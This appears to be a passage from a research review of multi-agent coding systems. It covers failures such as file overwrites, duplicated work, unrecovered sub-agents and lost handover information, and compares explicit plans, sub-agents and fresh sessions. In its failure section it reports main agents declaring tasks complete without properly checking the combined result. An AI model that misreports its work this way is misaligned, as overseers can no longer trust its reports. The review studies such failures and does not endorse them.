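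### Overwriting each other's files

Concurrent writing is the largest group of failures, with 213 cases. It accounts for 62.9% of the failures in Codex, whose main agent keeps working in the same files as its sub-agents. In one run, Codex's main agent had written and built a Rust program when a sub-agent replaced the main file with a differently organized version. The main agent noticed and lost time reconciling the two versions, but the result passed its test.

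Agents can also interfere with each other through files and programs outside the project. Two Claude Code sub-agents used the same temporary folder, `/tmp/t1`, for their test files. One deleted and recreated the folder while the other was working, so the other continued with the wrong files without detecting the change. In another run, a sub-agent replaced the computer's copy of Git, and other agents later ran their tests with the altered version.

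Separate workspaces are the most directly tested remedy. The usual method is a Git worktree, which gives each agent its own folder and line of changes with a shared project history. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* describes worktrees as the foundation of parallel agent work in 2026. In Geng and Neubig's experiment, agents with separate copies scored higher on both benchmarks than agents that shared files, even though each shared file had an assigned owner. But a worktree wouldn't have protected the `/tmp` folder or the copy of Git. Protecting those requires a separate container or virtual machine for each agent, like the ones Cognition gives its parallel Devins.

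Isolating agents prevents them from silently overwriting each other's work and exposes conflicts when the changes are merged, but it doesn't make the changes fit together. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate containers and asked each to add a different feature to the same code. The features were compatible but usually affected the same lines. The agents could message each other at any time but had no orchestrator. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

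Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still disagree about what the code should do. In one pair, both kept to their own lines but never discussed which parameter values to use. The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. In 26%, communication failed, for example when a question went unanswered.

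On a set of 46 tasks, success fell as the number of agents rose, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each additional agent had only brought another feature with the same independent chance of success, the rates for three and four would have been about 57% and 47%. The extra features therefore probably don't explain the whole decline.

Agreeing on the design early may reduce merge conflicts. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs had merge conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Khatua and colleagues did not control which agents planned, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks are easy to plan. Merge conflicts also didn't determine whether a run succeeded.

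Large teams of agents can nevertheless build working software in a shared codebase. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, at a cost of $20,000. A compiler has strong tests, which expose many incompatible changes soon after an agent makes them.

### Doing the same work twice

Two agents can also waste effort without damaging anything, by doing the same task. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured this in a simulation with up to 32 agents that chose from a common pool of tasks. The agents were simple programs, not language models, and the tasks were abstract units of work. With 32 agents, the results were:

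| Coordination | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

A lock stops two agents from working on a task at the same time. But once the first agent finishes and releases the lock, a second agent that doesn't know the task is done can take the lock and repeat the work. The shared record prevents this. The zero result follows almost directly from the design, though, because Sarkar programmed the agents to skip any task marked as finished. Sarkar also built the coordination tool, and notes that the size of the effect will differ for real agents, which can ignore both locks and records.

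Real agents can miss records in a shared log. *Stateless Language Agents* describes two Codex agents that were improving libexpat, a software library, and shared a log of their attempts. They submitted the same change two minutes apart. The second agent had read the log only at the start of its session, before the first had submitted anything. The second agent then posted a note saying what it would try next, so that others would avoid the same work, but the first had already checked the notes and pursued the same idea. The harness therefore needs to make agents reread the shared record before they start or submit work.

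Locks also cause problems when language models manage them. Cursor, a company that makes coding agents, first had agents with equal roles coordinate through a shared file. The agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and the design quickly failed. A later version added a separate agent to resolve conflicts, but The Decoder reports that this agent created more bottlenecks than it removed. These are one developer's experiences, without a controlled comparison, but they suggest leaving locks to the harness, which can release them automatically when an agent stops, as Sarkar's tool does.

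### Failures that nobody picks up

An orchestrator can limit the damage from a failed sub-agent by restarting it or doing the work itself, but in 42 cases it did neither. In one of these cases, a temporary limit on requests interrupted a Claude Code sub-agent that was looking for mistakes in how options were handled, and no agent took over the search. The final program failed one of 148 tests.

Restarting a stalled sub-agent doesn't help if the replacement has to start from scratch. Claude Code had a sub-agent design a Rust version of the Clipper software library, and relaunched the sub-agent with the same brief whenever it stalled. Each replacement reread the source code and repeated the same tests. After four attempts, time ran out and the project contained only a configuration file. Saving each sub-agent's findings to disk would let the next one continue, but Li and colleagues didn't try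 this. Anthropic's progress log does something similar between sessions.

In 18 cases, the main agent declared the task complete without properly checking the combined result. An independent check can catch such mistakes, and Geng and Neubig tested a version of this on the same eight libraries. When the orchestrator reviewed every sub-agent's code before merging it, 60.2% of tests passed, compared with 55.1% when sub-agents checked their own work, but the runs took 64% longer. With only eight libraries, the five-point gap could be due to chance, and the test doesn't show whether any improvement came from the second reviewer or the extra time.

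### What has changed since the first failure studies

The best-known earlier taxonomy is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, based on seven systems of the time, including ChatDev. The most common were repeating steps already taken (15.7% of failures) and acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%). None of the 14 is about agents overwriting each other's files or running out of time while waiting for a batch.

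Most of this difference comes from the systems' designs and from what the researchers chose to count. Products that run many sub-agents at once create conflicts that can't occur when agents take turns. Because Li and colleagues labelled only failures of coordination, a sub-agent that kept repeating its own command wouldn't appear in their totals. A list of categories can also miss many failures. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), researchers judged that MAST had no suitable category for 39 of 50 failures sampled from software projects, though MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

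Separate contexts have removed some of the old failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds no counterpart to MAST's lost conversations, restarted conversations or repeated steps in teams where each agent has its own context. But the four attempts at Clipper were a kind of repetition that separate contexts made possible, because no replacement agent had information about what the previous one had done.

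There is little direct evidence about newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to more recent models and found that repeated steps were still the most common failure. They were less frequent with Gemini 3 Flash than with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. This is consistent with gradual improvement, although Otani and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash also often repeated failed calls. A direct test would run old and new models in the same multi-agent system and label their runs with the same categories.

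### Is lost information rare, or hard to see?

Li and colleagues found only one case, out of 804, in which information was lost or distorted in a handover. We would expect more if short reports often lost important facts. They also found 23 incomplete briefs and five cases in which sub-agents building connected parts had no agreement on how the parts should fit together. In one of the five, a sub-agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755".

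An incomplete brief is much easier to spot than a lossy report. The task description states what the program must do, so an annotator can compare the brief with it. To find a lossy report, the annotator has to notice a fact in the sub-agent's record, see that the report omits it, and connect the omission to a later mistake. In the delta example, the annotator would have to link one test of an invented colour name to an error an hour later. The kappa of 0.77 is little evidence that annotators identify lossy reports reliably, because it covers all the patterns together and a pattern with one case hardly affects it.

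The count is similarly low in MAST, where agents withholding information made up less than 1% of failures. Cemri and colleagues discuss why missing information is hard to identify as a cause. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message and that language models used as judges can give conflicting accounts of what went wrong.

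Researchers who look specifically for omissions find more of them. *E2EDev* (2025) checked finished programs against detailed lists of requirements, and ChatDev was among the systems that left out the most. Its coding agent received only general guidance from another agent and never saw the detailed requirements. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gave agents puzzles that required each agent to share what it knew. With 78 examples, incomplete statements were one of the largest of the 16 categories of mistakes.

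ChatDev's fixed roles and these puzzles make omissions more likely, so the omission rates measured there don't apply to current coding products. But the single case in 804 is probably an undercount. In Smyth and colleagues' reviews, orchestrators passed on most of the defects that sub-agents found but often didn't mention unread files, which suggests looking for missed cases among omissions of that kind. A direct test would replay failed runs from the point where the orchestrator received its sub-agents' reports, give it their full records, and measure how often it avoided the mistake.

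## How do plans and sub-agents compare directly, and do they work better together?

Experiments on plans usually leave out sub-agents, and experiments on sub-agents rarely control whether the agents also keep a plan. A direct comparison needs four versions of the same agent: one with only an explicit plan, one with only sub-agents, one with both, and one with neither. All four should use the same model and the same amount of compute.

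If N, P, S and B are the success rates of these four versions, in that order, then

interaction = (B − S) − (P − N)

measures how much more a plan helps an agent that also has sub-agents. Suppose the agent succeeds on 50% of tasks with neither, 54% with a plan and 56% with sub-agents. If it reaches 60% with both, the interaction is zero and the two benefits simply add up. At 56%, the plan adds nothing once the agent has sub-agents, perhaps because both mainly stop it from quitting early. At 66%, each makes the other more useful.

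None of the experiments described so far includes all four versions, and a convincing one would have to be large. Judging by how much Lyu and colleagues' ProgramBench scores varied between reruns, detecting an interaction of two points would take at least 150 tasks. Running all four versions once on 150 tasks would cost roughly $11,000 at about $18 per run, the price of their runs with sub-agents. Li and colleagues spent about twice that comparing three products.

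### Adding one component at a time

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, came closest to this design. They started with mini-SWE, which gives the model only a command line, and added five components one at a time: file tools, a to-do list, context shortening, sub-agents, and skills, which are short guides the model can load when needed. A final version had all five. Two open models attempted all 200 ProgramBench tasks with each version.

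The researchers tried two sets of sub-agents. The general sub-agents had ordinary software development jobs, such as designing the architecture or writing code. The task-specific ones had jobs suited to ProgramBench: studying the original program, comparing the new program with it, and reviewing the result before submission. The costs in this table are estimates based on the published token counts, assuming that output costs five times as much as input and ignoring discounts for repeated input.

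| Version | Qwen3.7-Max, score | Qwen3.7-Max, cost | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic harness | 42.9 | – | 45.1 | – |
| With a to-do list | Slightly higher | +22% | Slightly higher | +3% |
| With general sub-agents | Lower | +12% | Lower | +52% |
| With task-specific sub-agents | 48.8 | +10% | 49.6 | −8% |
| With all components | 50.3 | +18% | 51.4 | +8% |

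Task-specific sub-agents helped much more than a to-do list and cost about the same as the basic harness. General sub-agents made results worse, so which jobs an agent delegates matters at least as much as whether it delegates.

The comparison still favours the sub-agents, because their jobs contain advice on how to approach ProgramBench. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent gained much of the same benefit when Lyu and colleagues told it to check its program against the original. A fairer plan-only version would have a to-do list that includes the same three jobs.

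Two cases suggest that better checking mattered. While rebuilding jq, a program for processing structured data, the agent in the basic harness ran the original 133 times and passed 24.7% of the tests. With all components, it ran the original 43 times but passed 68.2%. On the calendar program calcurse, the basic agent ran the original three times before it started writing and passed 61.7% of the tests. With all components, it ran the original 45 times and passed 75.2%.

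Hu and colleagues didn't test a list and sub-agents without the other components, but their version with all components gives a rough idea of what the combination might add. If the separate effects of the file tools, the task-specific sub-agents and context shortening added up, the total gain would be 5.6 points with Qwen and 4.2 with DeepSeek. The actual gains were 7.4 and 6.2. The remaining two points or so include the effects of the list, the skills, the general sub-agents and any interaction. A large extra benefit from combining a list with sub-agents therefore looks unlikely, although a large loss from something else could have offset it.

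### Fresh sessions instead of sub-agents

Lyu and colleagues also tested how much a sub-agent's empty context helps by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol each worked on three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, lightningcss (which shrinks website style sheets) and solar (a compiler for the programming language Solidity). Whenever the agent stopped, it received a message to continue.

After 8 to 12 hours, when a single agent's progress had slowed, the researchers continued from its code in three ways:

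- **Resumed session:** the agent kept its conversation, which the harness compacted when necessary.
- **Fresh sessions:** a single agent started with an empty context, and the researchers cleared it again every three hours. The agent still had the code and its notes.
- **New session with sub-agents:** a main agent also started with an empty context but could use up to 20 sub-agents.

The fresh sessions led the resumed session over the first hour in all six comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the lead was 0.3 to 0.7 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, it was 3.5 points, and this case shows how a list of open items can keep an agent busy with the wrong problem. The resumed agent's notes listed one open item, syntax highlighting, and it spent the whole hour checking that. Six hours later, it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a much wider range of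 features and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour.

In the other five comparisons, the resumed and fresh sessions ended with similar scores. To compare the fresh sessions with sub-agents, the researchers read both scores at the same total cost. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with two series of fresh sessions for each task:

| | delta | lightningcss | solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed at the start | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.4% |
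| After four fresh sessions | 78.3% | 81.1% | 71.6% |
| Average cost of the fresh sessions | $208 | $158 | $177 |
| With sub-agents, at the same cost | 80.6% | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| With sub-agents, at the end | 83.4%, $279 | 80.2%, $340 | 73.2%, $283 |

Two runs of the same setup could differ by 3 to 8 points, so the results at equal cost are effectively a tie. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the sub-agents ended about 1.5 points lower than the fresh sessions at equal cost, but they raised the score sooner, which can be worth paying for when time is short. The final figure for delta leaves out a second run with sub-agents, which had reached 78.7% before the main agent merged a sub-agent's work and left unresolved conflicts in the code, so the program no longer built.

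The fresh sessions resemble Anthropic's design for long projects, so the result suggests that this design can replace sub-agents when there is already code to improve. The result doesn't show how much the notes contributed, because no agent started with the code but not the notes.

### Modular code

When both setups started from nothing, GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better on delta with sub-agents. After spending $260, it had passed 84.0% of the tests with sub-agents and 75.2% without them. At equal cost, single agents remained at least 5.5 points behind, with or without fresh sessions.

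Lyu and colleagues suspect that the structure of the code caused the difference. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program into one file. With sub-agents, the program had 22 files, and the largest contained 12% of the code. On the two tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol divided its code into modules without sub-agents, using sub-agents improved results only slightly or made them worse.

Other results count against this explanation. On lightningcss, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent also wrote one large file, yet it ended up doing as well as the agent with sub-agents. Over 20 tasks in which agents stopped when they chose, the gain from sub-agents had a correlation of only 0.10 with how many more files they produced. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote nearly all of delta in one file, and there fresh sessions were enough to roughly match sub-agents. At a total cost of $153, the two series of fresh sessions had reached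 91.7% and 89.3%, compared with 90.1% for sub-agents that had started from nothing and 82.5% for the agent that kept its conversation.

Telling agents to write modular code helped only a little on delta. After four hours, ordinary single agents passed 54.1% of the tests, and agents with sub-agents passed 67.9%. Single agents that received the same instruction as the agents with sub-agents, to divide the work into modules, passed 57.6%. The instruction therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the difference between ordinary single agents and agents with sub-agents.

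### Why sub-agents did worse on solar

On solar, GPT-5.6 Sol ended at 46.0% with sub-agents and 66.4% without them. Two further runs with sub-agents reached 54% and 57%. In the worst run, the main agent added a check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file contains this pattern, so the compiler began to reject valid programs. The agent then ran 27 tests, but they all used one-line programs, which could not reveal the mistake.

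Such mistakes explain only part of the result. The single agent passed 434 tests that the agent with sub-agents failed. The agent with sub-agents had passed 138 of these earlier and then broken them, and it had never passed the other 296.

The researchers also gave the broken compiler to four new sessions, two with sub-agents and two without. All four wrote programs several lines long, found the faulty check within 38 minutes and fixed it. The score rose by an average of 10.4 points with sub-agents and 8.5 without them. An empty context apparently helped the agents try inputs that the previous agent had stopped considering.

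Sub-agents can help on the solar task. With Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, they raised the score from 81.3% to 91.5%, at 1.6 times the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.4% with sub-agents after four hours and 73.0% alone, but at equal cost the single agent scored 6.7 points higher. Most of these figures come from one run each, so they don't establish which models benefit from sub-agents.

### Which part of a combined system matters?

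*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied delegation and reasoning separately. The agents answered questions using three tools, which were web search, a code runner and a file reader. In one design, the main agent used the tools itself. In the other, an orchestrator gave each job to a sub-agent that had one of these tools. The researchers could switch written reasoning on or off for each agent. The orchestrator used its reasoning to divide the problem and decide what to do next, though reasoning isn't the same as an explicit plan.

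With Qwen3-8B in every role, the share of correct answers was:

| Design | GAIA | AIME | GPQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no reasoning | 15.2% | 20.0% | 39.9% | 10.5% |
| Single agent, with reasoning | 21.8% | 40.0% | 45.5% | 13.0% |
| Sub-agents, no reasoning | 12.7% | 20.0% | 42.4% | 11.0% |
| Sub-agents, with reasoning in the orchestrator | 23.0% | 55.0% | 58.6% | 14.0% |

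Without reasoning, sub-agents made little difference. With reasoning, they did better than the single agent on all four sets of questions. The interaction, calculated with reasoning in place of a plan, is 3.7 points on GAIA, 15.0 on AIME, 10.6 on GPQA and 0.5 on MuSiQue. None of these is more than about one and a half standard errors, because the tests are small (the AIME scores correspond to only 60 problems).

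The design with sub-agents also had a shared memory that stored subgoals, earlier steps and results, while the single agent had none. Some of the apparent benefit of delegation may come from this memory, which also kept the orchestrator's input short. With reasoning, the single agent used about 19,500 tokens per question and the system with sub-agents used 9,100 to 11,700, so higher token use doesn't explain the sub-agents' better results.

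The researchers then changed the size of the sub-agents while keeping the same 8-billion-parameter orchestrator. These are the results on GAIA:

| Size of the sub-agents | Orchestrator without reasoning | Orchestrator with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 23.6% |

Reasoning in the orchestrator added at least 10 points, compared with 3.1 points for reasoning only in the 8-billion-parameter sub-agents. When the orchestrator reasoned, making the sub-agents almost 19 times larger added less than one point. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's planning limits these systems more than the sub-agents' ability does.

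That conclusion probably depends on the work being simple. A reasoning orchestrator made only about one tool call per question, and a small model can run a search. Writing part of a program is harder, and Samway and colleagues found that a weak sub-agent can lower the score there.

Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in 2024, offers a more direct test of a stored plan. Its orchestrator kept one ledger with known facts and a plan, and another with the progress made so far. With a simpler orchestrator and no ledgers, performance on GAIA fell by 31%. This compares sub-agents with and without a written plan, but the ledgers also helped the orchestrator notice when work had stalled and replan. So we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the plan and how much from losing the record of progress. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

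### Two small comparisons

*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICLR conference, tested whether one agent should both plan and act. It compared three designs: a single GPT-4o agent, a design that split planning from acting but kept a shared memory, and a design that separated planning, acting and memory completely. Each design attempted 15 tasks at six levels of distraction.

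All three designs completed every task, so the experiment can't show which is more reliable. With few distractions, the single agent scored slightly higher for the quality of its work, such as 4.8 out of 10 for planning compared with 4.6 for the fully separated design. As distractions increased, the single agent's running time rose from 71 to 231 seconds, and the fully separated design's rose from 189 to 260. Sompalle recommends separate roles when there are many distractions because their running time grows more slowly, but the single agent was still faster at the highest level tested.

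*Compositional Skill Execution in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, ICML 2026) compared four single agents and four teams on a three-stage task. The agents had either all the background information or none. A team with a mid-range model needed as many rounds as a single agent with a top model, but it used five times as many tokens. A sequence of agents with fixed roles worked best with full information, but agents that reviewed each other's work did better without it.

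Giving agents the full history of earlier stages instead of a shortened one had the largest effect, raising success from 50% to 100%. This effect is too large to be chance, but it may not carry over to long tasks, where a full history fills the context. The ranking of designs is uncertain because the 132 trials were spread over eight designs and two conditions, with only about eight trials for each combination.

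### Moving sub-agents back into the main agent

Some developers have gone back to single agents. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised developers on when to use fewer sub-agents and how to move their work into the main agent's loop. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news article about this advice, describes the typical problem as a system that copies a company's organization chart, with different teams building separate sub-agents for invoices, shipping and returns. The sub-agents' work overlaps, details get lost at each handover, and nobody measures the overall result.

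Anthropic recommends a single agent that loads skills and tools only when it needs them. According to KIberblick, this was often better in customers' projects than sub-agents or one very long prompt, and usually cheaper and faster. One customer measured about twice the speed. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and these anecdotes may leave out projects where the change didn't help.

Dividing the work by stage can cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that used separate agents to plan, carry out and review the work. These agents lost context at each handover and used more tokens on coordination than on the task. This is a reason to let the agent that does the work keep its own plan, but a separate planner can also help. Erdogan and colleagues trained a model specifically for planning, and it raised success on website tasks.

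When GPT-4o was still recent, Neubig argued in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, from experience with the coding agent OpenHands, that fixed roles fail when a task doesn't fit them. For example, an agent that checks a repair may need to search for related files but lack the tool for it. In Neubig's view, a single agent with general tools avoids this problem, loses less context and is easier to maintain. The article contains no experiment. Sub-agents did better in Neubig's later experiment with Geng, so the argument doesn't apply to every form of delegation.

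Better models may be one reason for the return to simpler designs. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which become outdated as models improve. Hu and colleagues found some support for this on 300 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode, a more elaborate harness, beat mini-SWE by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max but by only 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. On 70 ProgramBench tasks, however, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. A stronger model may need less help with a short repair but still make better use of a complex harness on a long task.

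Atlassian, the company behind the project-management software Jira, gives the most detailed account of such a change. Its assistant, Rovo, used to have a separate sub-agent for each product. The orchestrator received only their summaries, so it missed connections between products and couldn't recover well from errors. In the new design, one agent calls all the tools and receives their full output.

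After Atlassian removed the sub-agents from its system, accuracy on a set of difficult questions rose from 71% to 77%, but a measure of satisfaction in a test with real users rose by only 0.83%. Atlassian also made many other changes, so we can't tell from these results how much removing the sub-agents helped. The old system could take only a few steps and had a 10-minute limit, while the new one can take up to 150 steps and has 20 minutes. The new system also shortens its context and has at least 14 skills.

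The new Rovo still combines planning with delegation. Its to-do list tool is one of the few tools that stay in the agent's context at every step. When a question has several independent parts, such as checking error reports, design documents and customer feedback, the agent starts a copy of itself as a sub-agent for each part.
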